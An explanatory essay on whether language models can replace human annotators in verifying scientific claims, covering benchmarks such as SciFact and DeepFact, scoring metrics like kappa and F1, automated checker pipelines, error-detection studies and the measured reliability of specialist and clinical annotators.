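# Can a model replace human annotators in judging whether scientific statements are true?

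## What it means to judge whether a scientific statement is true

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement about a scientific finding. A person or program checks a claim, usually one sentence long, against evidence and gives a verdict such as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Peer reviewers do this when they compare a manuscript's conclusions with its tables, and doctors do it when a patient brings in a claim from the internet. Researchers have been trying to automate the work for years, recently mostly with large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. People called annotators still do much of the checking, and they also supply the verdicts against which researchers score the programs. Whether a language model could replace them depends a good deal on what the job involves.

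*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin et al., 2020) presents SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with verdicts. One claim is that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies. Its verdict is "supported", based on an abstract reporting that adult *Drosophila* lived longer on a diet containing the drug. To reach that verdict, an annotator has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly and infer slower aging from a longer life, an inference most readers would accept.

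### Source support, literature support and truth

An annotator judging a claim could be deciding whether the cited source supports it, whether the research literature as a whole supports it, or whether it is true. These questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer.

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) told annotators to judge whether claims were supported by a source, not whether they were true. They were testing a way to check answers that language models write for veterinarians, where each answer comes with quoted excerpts from research papers. Annotators saw the excerpts and a list of claims, and marked each claim yes or no. The guideline reads: "Do not judge whether the claim is factually correct in general." Annotators must therefore mark a true claim "no" if the excerpts don't support it, and a vet who thinks a drug dose in an excerpt is wrong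 must still mark a claim that repeats it "yes". This makes the job manageable because everything the annotator needs is on the screen, but an answer could still harm an animal even if every claim in it is supported.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, judge statements against the wider literature because they consider support from a cited source too narrow a test. They study deep research reports, which are long surveys that a language model compiles by searching the web. Many sentences in these reports cite nothing, they point out, and a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A sentence counts as supported if at least one source backs every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It counts as contradictory if a reliable source refutes any part and no equally strong evidence supports that part. All other sentences are inconclusive.

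A verdict based on one source can differ from a verdict based on the whole literature. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wadden and colleagues' software searched for evidence on the claim that patients with coronavirus responded well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. It found one abstract reporting that viral loads fell after treatment and another reporting that the drugs had failed, so the correct label for the claim depends on which abstract it is checked against. Wadden and colleagues acknowledge that giving the claim a single overall label would require a team of experts to carry out a systematic review, which is a formal search and weighing of all the relevant studies. They settled for labelling one claim against one abstract at a time.

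Even a perfect reading of the literature may not reveal whether a statement is true. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) lists two reasons: new research makes older evidence obsolete, and studies of the same question reach different conclusions. Relevant studies may also not exist. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of randomized trials. One poster suspected that grapefruit changes how two epilepsy drugs work. This is either true or false, but no trial has examined it, and one may never be feasible. The researchers asked the experts for one verdict based on the abstracts alone and an optional second verdict based on clinical experience, so that neither would influence the other.

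Almost all research on automatic checkers measures whether a source or the literature supports a statement, and uses that support as a proxy for truth. The proxy is fairly good for questions that have been settled for decades, but poor at the edge of research. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own checker, which can review papers but cannot run experiments.

If the only verdicts are yes and no, a claim that the evidence refutes gets the same label as a claim that the evidence doesn't address, though a reader would want to treat them very differently. SciFact has three labels (supports, refutes, not enough information). Joseph and colleagues used six, including partial support and partial refutation. Huang and colleagues collected three verdicts but merged contradictory and inconclusive into "unsupported" when they scored checkers. Scores from studies with different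 labels are not directly comparable.

### Who gives the verdicts

The cheapest annotators are crowd workers, members of the public whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task. Wadden and colleagues thought them adequate for political claims but not for scientific ones, which they believed require extensive domain knowledge. That view may be a little too strict, since non-experts in the *SciClops* (2021) experiments checked scientific claims more accurately when they also saw related papers, news articles and earlier fact-checks.

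Studies use the word "expert" for people with very different levels of training. SciFact's verdicts came from three specialists in language processing, five undergraduates in the life sciences and five graduate students. Of the 18 annotators in the veterinary study, six were practitioners with at least three years' experience and twelve were students or recent graduates. Huang and colleagues chose current PhD students because professors in pilot work had often been less attuned to fine detail. Each student checked reports in a specialty in which they had published.

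A paper's own authors can serve as annotators without knowing it. *Peerispect* (2026) has a rule for turning an author's reply to a peer reviewer into a verdict on the reviewer's claim about the manuscript. The claim is supported if the author agrees with it, contradicted if the author disputes it and points to evidence in the manuscript, and partially supported if the author accepts it with a qualification. Authors know their papers better than anyone, but they also want them accepted, so they may concede small points they don't agree with.

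*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of evidence matters. Two language models labelled the same 800 reviewer claims twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the manuscript alone, and a human settled their disagreements each time. The final labels included 84 claims marked "not determined" when based on the discussions, compared with 359 when based on the manuscripts. The two sets of labels matched on only 175 of the 800 claims.

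The reference label is the verdict researchers treat as correct when they score a checker. Papers often call it the gold label or ground truth, which suggests more certainty than the labelling process justifies. In the veterinary study, it is the average of three people's yes-or-no answers. When Huang and colleagues ran their checker on SciFact, it matched 84.6% of the reference labels. They then reviewed the disagreements, attributed many of them to faulty labels or ambiguous claims, and raised their estimate of the checker's accuracy to 94.7%. They had a stake in the result because they had built the checker, but a ten-point increase is too large to ignore.

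A model judge is a language model that gives verdicts on text, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Kartáč and colleagues compared nine model judges with their veterinary annotators. In *Peerify*, models also helped make the reference labels, so testing model judges against those labels may be circular.

### The pattern SciFact set

SciFact's design still shapes the field. Wadden and colleagues began with sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators rewrote each sentence as a short, checkable claim without looking at the cited abstract, and different annotators then labelled the claim against that abstract. Since scientists mostly cite papers that agree with them, this produced few refuted claims. An expert therefore wrote negations, usually by reversing the direction of an effect, so "protects against severe anemia" became "raises vulnerability to severe anemia". The collection has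 5,183 abstracts and 1,409 claims, of which 556 are supported, 337 are refuted and 516 lack enough information.

They used abstracts because these are quick to label, more than 60% of the cited abstracts contained the evidence, and annotators in earlier projects had agreed poorly on full papers. The drawback is that a claim may rest on a table in the body of the article. *RefVerifier* (2026) notes this limitation and lists later collections that draw evidence from whole papers, including Citation-Integrity in biomedicine.

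Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, made claims false by having annotators alter the table or figure instead of the claim, for example by changing a cell or swapping a legend. They did this because an edited claim can carry traces of the editing, and a program may learn to spot those instead of reading the evidence. In their competition, a system got credit for a claim only if it judged the claim correctly against both the original and the altered evidence. The top systems scored 98.1% by comparing the two versions, while the best system that judged each version by itself scored 73.8%. The lower score is the relevant one for a reviewer, who has no altered copy to compare with the manuscript.

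### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

Suppose a checker gives verdicts on 100 claims, of which the reference labels mark half as supported. (The figures in both tables are invented.)

| | Reference: supported | Reference: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: supported | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Checker: not supported | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference, here 45 + 35 out of 100, or 80%. Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. Of the 60 claims the checker marked as supported, 45 matched the reference, so its precision for that label is 75%. The reference marks 50 claims as supported, and the checker found 45 of them, so its recall is 90%. A lenient checker tends to have high recall and low precision, while a strict checker tends to have low recall and high precision.

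Kartáč and colleagues used a model to sort quotations that did not match their source, then checked 100 of its decisions by hand. Nineteen of the quotations were fabricated. The model's precision for that label was 0.89 and its recall 0.84, which means it labelled 18 quotations as fabricated, 16 of them correctly, and missed three.

Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. In the table the checker marks 60% of claims as supported and the reference 50%. If the checker had dealt out its verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "supported" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of claims and "not supported" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

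kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers most often use the same formula to compare two annotators, without a reference label. On a common scale that Joseph and colleagues cite, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. SciFact's annotators reached 0.75 on the 232 claim–abstract pairs that Wadden and colleagues had labelled twice.

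In a different batch, 90 of the 100 claims are supported. The same checker still gets 90% of the supported claims and 70% of the others right.

| | Reference: supported | Reference: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: supported | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| Checker: not supported | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy rises to 88%, but kappa falls to 0.47. When nearly every claim has the same label, two parties who both use that label most of the time will often agree by chance, here on 77% of claims. Kappa counts only agreement beyond that level, which can be at most 23 percentage points, and the checker's 12 errors remove more than half of those.

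This is partly a quirk of the formula, but the checker's "not supported" verdicts also became less reliable. In the first batch, 35 of 40 were right; in the second, only 7 of 16 were. Anyone using the checker to catch bad claims would notice the difference. A program that labeled every claim in the second batch "supported" would be 90% accurate, which is better than the checker, but would have a kappa of 0.

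Lopsided batches are common in practice. Of about 4,000 scientific claims in the *SciClops* study that already had published verdicts, 79.8% were false. One subset of *Peerify* consists of 500 sentences taken from the manuscripts, all supported by design. A checker that made a single mistake on those sentences would have a kappa of exactly 0. Skew probably also explains part of the low kappa in the last round of Joseph and colleagues' study, which was 0.124 even though 20 of 25 expert verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". Joseph and colleagues attribute the low figure to real differences in judgment. The experts did differ, but when four in five verdicts are identical, chance agreement is at least 64%. The round also covered only five claims, which is very few for calculating kappa.

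### Why replace the annotators

The main reasons to replace human annotators are cost and speed. Huang and colleagues report that one difficult claim can take an expert hours, and a single deep research report may contain hundreds of claims. Experts spent over 400 hours on their collection of 944 claims. At an average of roughly $30 an hour, that comes to about $13 a claim across several rounds of checking. Their automatic checker, running on GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 a claim. In peer review, the problem is mostly a shortage of time. Editors rarely get to compare every statement in a review with the paper, according to Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues.

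Replacing human annotators with a model is useful only if the model's verdicts are good enough. The usual standard is a set of human verdicts, which come from the people the model would replace. Those verdicts can be unreliable. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists working unaided in their own fields got only 60.8% of claims with known answers right. When a model disagrees with a reference label, either may be wrong, but an accuracy score always counts the disagreement as the model's mistake.

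## How an automated checker reaches a verdict, and where it fails

Automated checkers usually work in steps. They identify what the claim refers to, split it into smaller claims, search for evidence, read the results, compare them with the claim and reach a verdict. Information can be lost at any step, and the verdict rarely shows where.

### One claim, step by step

Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, collected 7,033 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from papers on language processing. One of them is that language models may have "degraded" because language has changed over the past few years. Out of context, it is unclear which models or what kind of language this refers to. Maab and Yamagishi therefore had GPT-4 rewrite about half of the claims so that each would make sense alone, using its source paper's title and abstract.

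The rewritten claim adds that the changes in language apply "particularly within the context of social media". This makes evidence easier to find but also makes the claim stronger. A study that found the same decline in every kind of text would support the original but not the rewrite. In another claim, about correcting Japanese grammar, rewriting changed the problem of collecting "paired sentences" to one of collecting "large error corpora". Rewriting consistently improved the models' verdicts, so it probably does more good than harm.

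Splitting the claim carries a similar risk. A program might split it into three smaller claims: language has changed over the past few years, language models perform worse than they did, and the change in language caused the decline. This omits the word "may", so a tentative claim is now stated as fact. If the program also drops the claim about the cause, the remaining two could both be true even if the original is false.

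Careful splitting can keep such losses low. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors reviewed 469 small claims that a program had extracted from medical conclusions and judged 96.4% of them faithful to the original sentence. The program has extra steps to restore missing references, comparisons and conditions. But a conclusion can contain dozens of small claims, so even this error rate leaves about one distorted claim in most conclusions. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by checking whole sentences, but a long sentence then fails if one part of it is bad.

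*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a biomedical checker called Atomic+Search. The user supplies a claim and one document, such as an abstract. A language model splits the claim into smaller claims, and the program cuts the document into overlapping windows of about 420 characters, or a few sentences. For each small claim, the program picks the window closest in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A small model then estimates the probability that the window supports the small claim. The claim counts as supported if the probability is 0.80 or more and as refuted if it is 0.25 or less. The program searches approved websites, such as PubMed and the World Health Organization's, only if the probability falls between those values, and then repeats the estimate with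 the extra text. A larger model uses the results to give the verdict.

The weak point is the matching, because text that is close in meaning to a claim may only share its subject and give no evidence about whether it is true. For the claim about degraded language models, the passages that Maab and Yamagishi's retrieval program ranked closest raise the question of why models trained on older language may fail on newer text and introduce a test, but none reports a result. The reference label is "supported", so a checker that mistook these passages for evidence would still be scored as correct.

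*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation doesn't support the specific point it is cited for. Models nearly always caught the easy mismatches. When the citation led to the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the mismatches in a set drawn from judicial opinions. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer raised its score from 48.5% to 59.8%. Scientific citations may be easier or harder to check, but they pose the same difficulty, because a paper on the right drug and disease may not cover the dose in question.

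Vinod and Erk's cut-offs also mark a small claim as refuted when the passage merely doesn't mention it, since that too gives a low probability of support. The larger model sees the document too and can correct this. It turned out to matter most when Vinod and Erk removed one component at a time and tested the program on 300 biomedical claims. They scored it by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is low if either is low:

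F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full program had an F1 of 66.7%. Without the web search it fell to 62.0%, and without splitting claims into smaller ones it fell to 60.3%. Replacing the final model with a majority vote among the small claims lowered it to 52.1%, probably because the vote would accept a claim with three true parts and one false part, which is still false. The full program is still far from replacing an annotator. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on refuted claims, was 68.7%, and guessing would give 50%.

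### Snippets and whole documents

Many checkers were built for general claims, which a line or two from a web page can often settle. SAFE splits a text into small claims, runs a series of Google searches on each one, and judges it by the snippets (short extracts) in the results. VeriScore works similarly but makes a single pass and skips uncheckable statements. FactCheck-GPT also checks whether each piece of evidence agrees with the claim, then suggests corrections. After each search, FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again.

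Huang and colleagues designed DeepFact-Eval to check claims in long research reports. It reads the whole report to understand what a sentence means, then plans several different searches. A language model summarises each document the searches find. Because summaries omit details, the program also writes follow-up questions for each document about the details the claim depends on. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it searches again, and continues until it reaches a verdict or runs out of budget.

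In March 2026, Huang and colleagues compared these systems on 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields. The set included 143 hidden test claims, 120 of which they had deliberately falsified. Of the 501 claims that were not falsified, 27% were unsupported. The table also includes GPT-Researcher, a general research program that they repurposed as a checker. It gives precision and recall for the label "supported", and all rows but the last use GPT-4.1.

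| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
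| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | – |

All four snippet checkers were less accurate than a program that answered "supported" every time. Such a program would have been about 60% accurate, because roughly 60% of the test claims were supported.

These checkers have higher precision than recall because they usually answer "unsupported" when a search finds no match. Claims in research reports rarely match a single sentence in a source. The evidence may be spread over a methods section, a table and a paragraph of discussion, so no short extract contains all of it. SAFE rejected about three in five of the supported claims, for this or other reasons. When a snippet does closely match a claim, "supported" is usually right. Even so, "high precision" is a generous description, since approving claims at random would have given a precision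 of about 60%.

GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake. It approved nearly all the supported claims but also most of the unsupported ones, because it accepted sources that were only on the same topic. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 a claim and slightly lowered its accuracy. DeepFact-Eval asks follow-up questions to avoid accepting such sources, and they seem to work. Even with Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, DeepFact-Eval reached 72.5%, ahead of every rival running on GPT-4.1.

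Huang and colleagues built both DeepFact-Eval and the test used to evaluate it. Experts had revised the test's reference labels over several rounds, partly in response to cases where DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from them, which may have moved the labels closer to those verdicts. This could explain some of DeepFact-Eval's 25-point lead over the best snippet checker, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

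Checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 with the full version. Checking related claims in groups of ten, so that they share searches and documents, would cut this to about $63. However, about 24% of the claims that the grouped version approved were unsupported, compared with 14% for the full version, while recall stayed about the same. Anyone screening a report with the grouped version therefore has most reason to doubt the claims it approves.

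### What a checker has to see

A checker can't detect a mismatch with a source it hasn't been given, but many systems have a model judge assess an answer without the material behind it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of withholding the source by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without it. They used general text, such as news summaries and answers to everyday questions.

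An automated judge can miss an error when it is given only a reply and not the sources behind it. In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. One of those passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, and a careful person might well have agreed. The judge caught the error when Kumar and colleagues gave it the passages.

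The pattern held across a large collection of statements with known labels. Giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587, only a little better than guessing, to 0.775–0.795. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the worst judge with the source still beat the best one without it. A team with a limited budget would do better to spend it on finding the right document than on a more expensive model.

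With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. This may not hold for snippet checkers, which have to find the right document first, because Kumar and colleagues took their extracts from a document they already knew was the right one. When the judge was given a plausible but incorrect source of the same length, the number of false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9.

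Scientific papers also make the relevant tenth harder to find. For *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) had PhD students mark the main claims in 100 AI papers and link each to its evidence, which might be several pages away. They then asked six models to recover the claims and evidence in this collection, called CLAIM-BENCH. The best F1 was 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence. GPT-4-Turbo, which had the best evidence score, found 69% of the marked passages, but the students had marked only 34% of the passages it offered. Some of the others may have been good evidence, since the students marked fewer than four passages per paper on average. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better, but the study shows that evidence is harder to locate than claims. Asking for the evidence for each claim separately helped a good deal but took much more computation.

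### When the published paper is wrong

Even a checker that reads the right paper and compares it correctly with the claim will reach a false verdict if the paper is wrong. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find errors in published research. Their collection, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors. The papers' own authors had admitted every error, either by withdrawing the paper or in reply to a critic on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The most common errors were faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated figures (27), and 32 of the errors led to a retraction.

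Each model received the text and images of a paper and had to list its errors with their locations. A listed error counted as correct only if its location matched that of an admitted error and another model confirmed that the two were the same. The best system, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the admitted errors (recall). It listed about four errors per paper, and 6.1% of those matched an admitted error (precision). The models also rarely found the same errors when they read a paper again.

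The scoring partly explains the low precision. Son and colleagues treated the list of admitted errors as complete, so when a model found a genuine mistake that nobody had admitted, they counted it as a false alarm. They considered such cases very unlikely, but the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes a documented example. The share of the model's criticisms that were true could therefore be higher than 6.1%.

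Newer systems do much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on the mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that had faulty equations or proofs. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports. It found 89.7% of the errors, while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2% when it read each paper once. Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside the original 21.1%, but that comparison exaggerates the progress because, as they warn, they graded more leniently than Son and colleagues.

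The 21.1% also covers duplicated figures, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 had already reached 62.6% with four attempts. The new test has only 29 errors, of which the tool missed three, so its true detection rate could easily be ten points lower. The progress is real, but a good part of the jump from 21% to 90% comes from a narrower set of errors and more lenient grading.

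Most other recent tests plant errors in existing papers, so that researchers know what there is to find. The best systems now catch seven or eight in ten:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. The best combination of model and review software found 71.6%.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest of eleven systems found 30.
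- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. The best systems found 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

A single model's detection rate varies a great deal with the test and the prompt, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42 of Litvak's 100 errors. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, it found 11.9% of the errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 37.3% when given detailed instructions.

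Different models miss different errors, so combining them helps. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 of 100. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged that they were missing. A checker that compares claims with the text it is given has no claim to compare when a sentence is missing. A good human reviewer might have noticed the omissions, but Litvak didn't test any.

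Misquoted sources are hard for automated checkers to catch, for the reason Kumar and colleagues identified. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues' system, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, and the researchers suspect this is because the models already knew that literature from training. If so, models will be least reliable at checking citations in small or obscure fields, where human specialists are also hardest to find.

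False alarms are a bigger obstacle to replacing people than missed errors, and researchers measure them less often. Litvak didn't measure them, though GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and found only 71 errors. Some of the other comments were no doubt right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems, but they counted only clear-cut criticisms, not tentative ones, and language models did most of the judging.

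Other results are much worse. On *SciReview*, a test with errors planted by experts, GPT-5.4 found an average of 62% of the errors, which drops to 10% if a single false alarm disqualifies a run. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article it read from eight journals, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of them. Because these verdicts hardly vary, they don't help readers decide which articles to trust.

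Users notice the false alarms too. Over 4,700 conference submissions went through Google's tool before the deadline, and most of the authors who answered a survey found the feedback helpful. At the machine learning conference, 35.4% reported that it had found a significant gap in their theory. But only 64.8% there, and 55.8% at a theoretical computer science conference, considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own papers and can quickly dismiss a bad comment, but these errors would be a serious problem for an editor who took the tool's verdicts as final.

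Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. After eight runs per paper, the checkers still missed roughly 40% of the errors and reported several per paper that matched no known error. Together with the Google result, this puts the detection rate for real mathematical errors somewhere between 60% and 90%, depending on the system and the grader. There is much less evidence for real errors in laboratory science, and the old SPOT scores on duplicated figures are discouraging.

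### Claims that no single paper settles

Many important medical claims concern what all the studies show, so a checker would have to do something close to a systematic review. Jung and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do this. They took 9,107 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, and turned the aim of each into a question. Systems had to search the web and write a conclusion, which the researchers compared with the reviewers' own.

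To stop systems from simply looking up the answer, they blocked Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review in question. They split both conclusions into small claims. Recall was the share of the reviewers' claims that appeared in the system's conclusion. Precision rewarded support from the review and penalised contradiction:

precision = (share of claims supported) × (1 − share of claims contradicted)

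If a conclusion has ten small claims, with six supported and one contradicted, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best of eight systems, o3-deep-research, had an F1 of only 0.337.

The 34% score is not a measure of accuracy, because a system loses precision for any true statement that the review doesn't mention. Writing a conclusion from scratch is also harder than judging one that someone else has written. The low score is still a warning, because checking a claim about all the evidence requires finding and weighing the same studies. DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% comes mostly from claims that require much less searching and weighing.

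Scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.172 without the blocking, so part of the checkers' apparent skill at weighing evidence comes from finding a review that has already done it. Relying on a good review is a sensible way to check a claim, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence could reach the Cochrane reviews and still scored only 0.361 to 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted the review. The lower scores, from tests with blocking, are a better guide to how checkers will perform on claims that nobody has reviewed.

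Reading a paper is not always enough to tell whether its claims are true. If a lab mislabelled its samples and nobody noticed, the paper may be consistent and its conclusion still false. SPOT leaves out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, so its scores are low even for errors that are visible in the paper. A program can sometimes go further by re-running an analysis or checking a formal proof, but for most empirical claims, somebody has to repeat the experiment.

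If nobody has done the relevant experiment, as with the Reddit question about grapefruit and epilepsy drugs, the right verdict is "inconclusive". A checker also gives this verdict when its search misses relevant studies. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the question needs a new trial or a better search. To be useful here, a checker would have to report where it searched and what it found, so that a specialist could judge whether anything was missing.

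## How reliable human verdicts are

When researchers score an automated checker against human verdicts, they assume those verdicts are right. They usually defend this by showing that their annotators agree, but people who agree can share a mistake. To measure the annotators' accuracy, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know. Huang and colleagues planted such claims in their study of deep research reports, and specialists got almost four in ten of them wrong.

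### Specialists in their own fields

Huang and colleagues' annotators worked without help from a model but under otherwise favorable conditions. They were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had written a first-author paper and reviewed papers in their area. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they knew well. Three AI systems wrote reports answering the questions, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so at three per student, the result is based on about five people.

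The researchers drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims central to its argument and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, which had known answers and looked like the others. The students knew their batches contained tests, and they had to pass them to earn full pay.

To make a false test claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error. This is much less work than checking an unfamiliar claim, because they only had to confirm that the change had made the sentence wrong. They modelled the errors on mistakes they had seen in AI-written reports:

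- One sentence credited a 2025 paper with a finding about mobile pieces of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance, and a 2012 paper with a finding about less mobile resistance genes. The researchers swapped the two papers.
- Another put resistance genes in soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. They changed this to one in 300.
- A third reported that persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores in a study of 245 Duolingo learners. They made it the "primary factor", with little influence from motivation or age.

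All three edited sentences sound plausible, and even a specialist would probably have to open the source to catch the first two. The true test claims were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, with an explicit citation. A model and then a person had checked each one against its source.

The students gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden test claims, or 87 of 143, while reporting high confidence. Bad test claims don't explain the result, because when Huang and colleagues revealed the claims and how they had made them about a month later, the students accepted 99.3% of the intended answers. Someone who has just seen how a claim was edited is unlikely to dispute the intended answer, but specialists would surely have objected if many of the "false" claims had been true.

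### What the 60.8% measures

Of the 143 hidden test claims, 120 were deliberately false. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have been useless as an annotator but would have scored 83.9%, 23 points higher than the specialists. The students had no reason to expect that five in six test claims would be false, since only 27% of the other claims in their batches turned out to be unsupported.

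Huang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the true and false test claims, but the total score limits the possibilities. The students caught 64 of the 120 false claims if they were right about all 23 true ones, and 87 if they were wrong about all 23. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, probably near the lower end, because the true claims were easy to confirm.

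The 60.8% is therefore mostly a measure of how often specialists notice a subtle error. It is a poor estimate of how often they are right about an ordinary report. Suppose they recognised 21 of the 23 true claims, or 91%. They must then have caught 66 of the 120 false ones, or 55%. If natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, their accuracy on a batch with 27% unsupported claims would be about

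0.73 × 0.91 + 0.27 × 0.55 = 0.81

This annotator would approve 45% of the unsupported claims despite an accuracy of 81%, and finding those claims is the main reason to check a report.

Missed errors also distort the scores of automated checkers. If Huang and colleagues had used the students' first verdicts as reference labels, a perfect checker would have scored only 60.8% on the hidden test claims. The students' accuracy later rose to 90.9% as they reviewed verdicts and evidence from models, so they could usually recognise the right answer once they were shown the evidence.

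### Doctors and claims from Reddit

The five clinical experts who checked Reddit claims for Joseph and colleagues gave different verdicts even though they had evidence to consult. The researchers recruited them through the freelance site Upwork, choosing from 117 applicants after a trial task and interviews. For each claim, a program picked ten abstracts from a database of about 800,000 randomized trial abstracts. The experts marked how well the patients, treatment and outcome in each abstract matched those in the claim, and whether the abstract was relevant overall. They then gave a verdict and explained it in a paragraph. Each claim took them about 20 minutes.

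All five experts checked the same 20 claims over three rounds. Joseph and colleagues discussed disagreements with them during each round and revised the guidelines. Before the last round, they also improved the search, spelled out the patients, treatment and outcome in each claim, and tried to remove claims that no trial could test. Agreement in that round was still poor:

| What the experts judged | Kappa |
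|---|---|
| Whether the patients match | 0.416 |
| Whether the treatment matches | 0.714 |
| Whether the outcome matches | 0.200 |
| Whether the abstract is relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supports or refutes the claim | 0.170 |
| Overall verdict from the ten abstracts | 0.124 |
| Verdict from clinical experience | −0.184 |

The experts could mostly tell whether a trial had tested the right treatment. They often disagreed about whether it had measured the right outcome, and so about whether it was relevant. Clinical experience didn't help. Their kappa was negative, which means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

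The figure for the overall verdict makes agreement look worse than it was, because 20 of the 25 verdicts were "No Relevant Abstracts". All five experts gave that verdict for three of the five claims, so every disagreement was about the other two. If the figure was calculated with the usual formula for several annotators, any two experts gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, against 66% expected by chance. Two disputed claims are too few to show how often doctors disagree in general, and Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

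A claim from an earlier round better shows how far apart experts can be. A Reddit user with lupus wrote that a rheumatologist wanted to put them back on prednisone to reduce inflammation in their kidneys, and also mentioned a second drug, Cytoxan. After reading the same ten abstracts, some experts concluded that the evidence fully or partly supported the claim, while one concluded that the evidence partly refuted it. Another considered none of the abstracts relevant because, by this expert's reading, every group in every trial had taken prednisone, so no trial could show the drug's effect. That objection is logically sound, but the patient would probably have learned more from the other answers.

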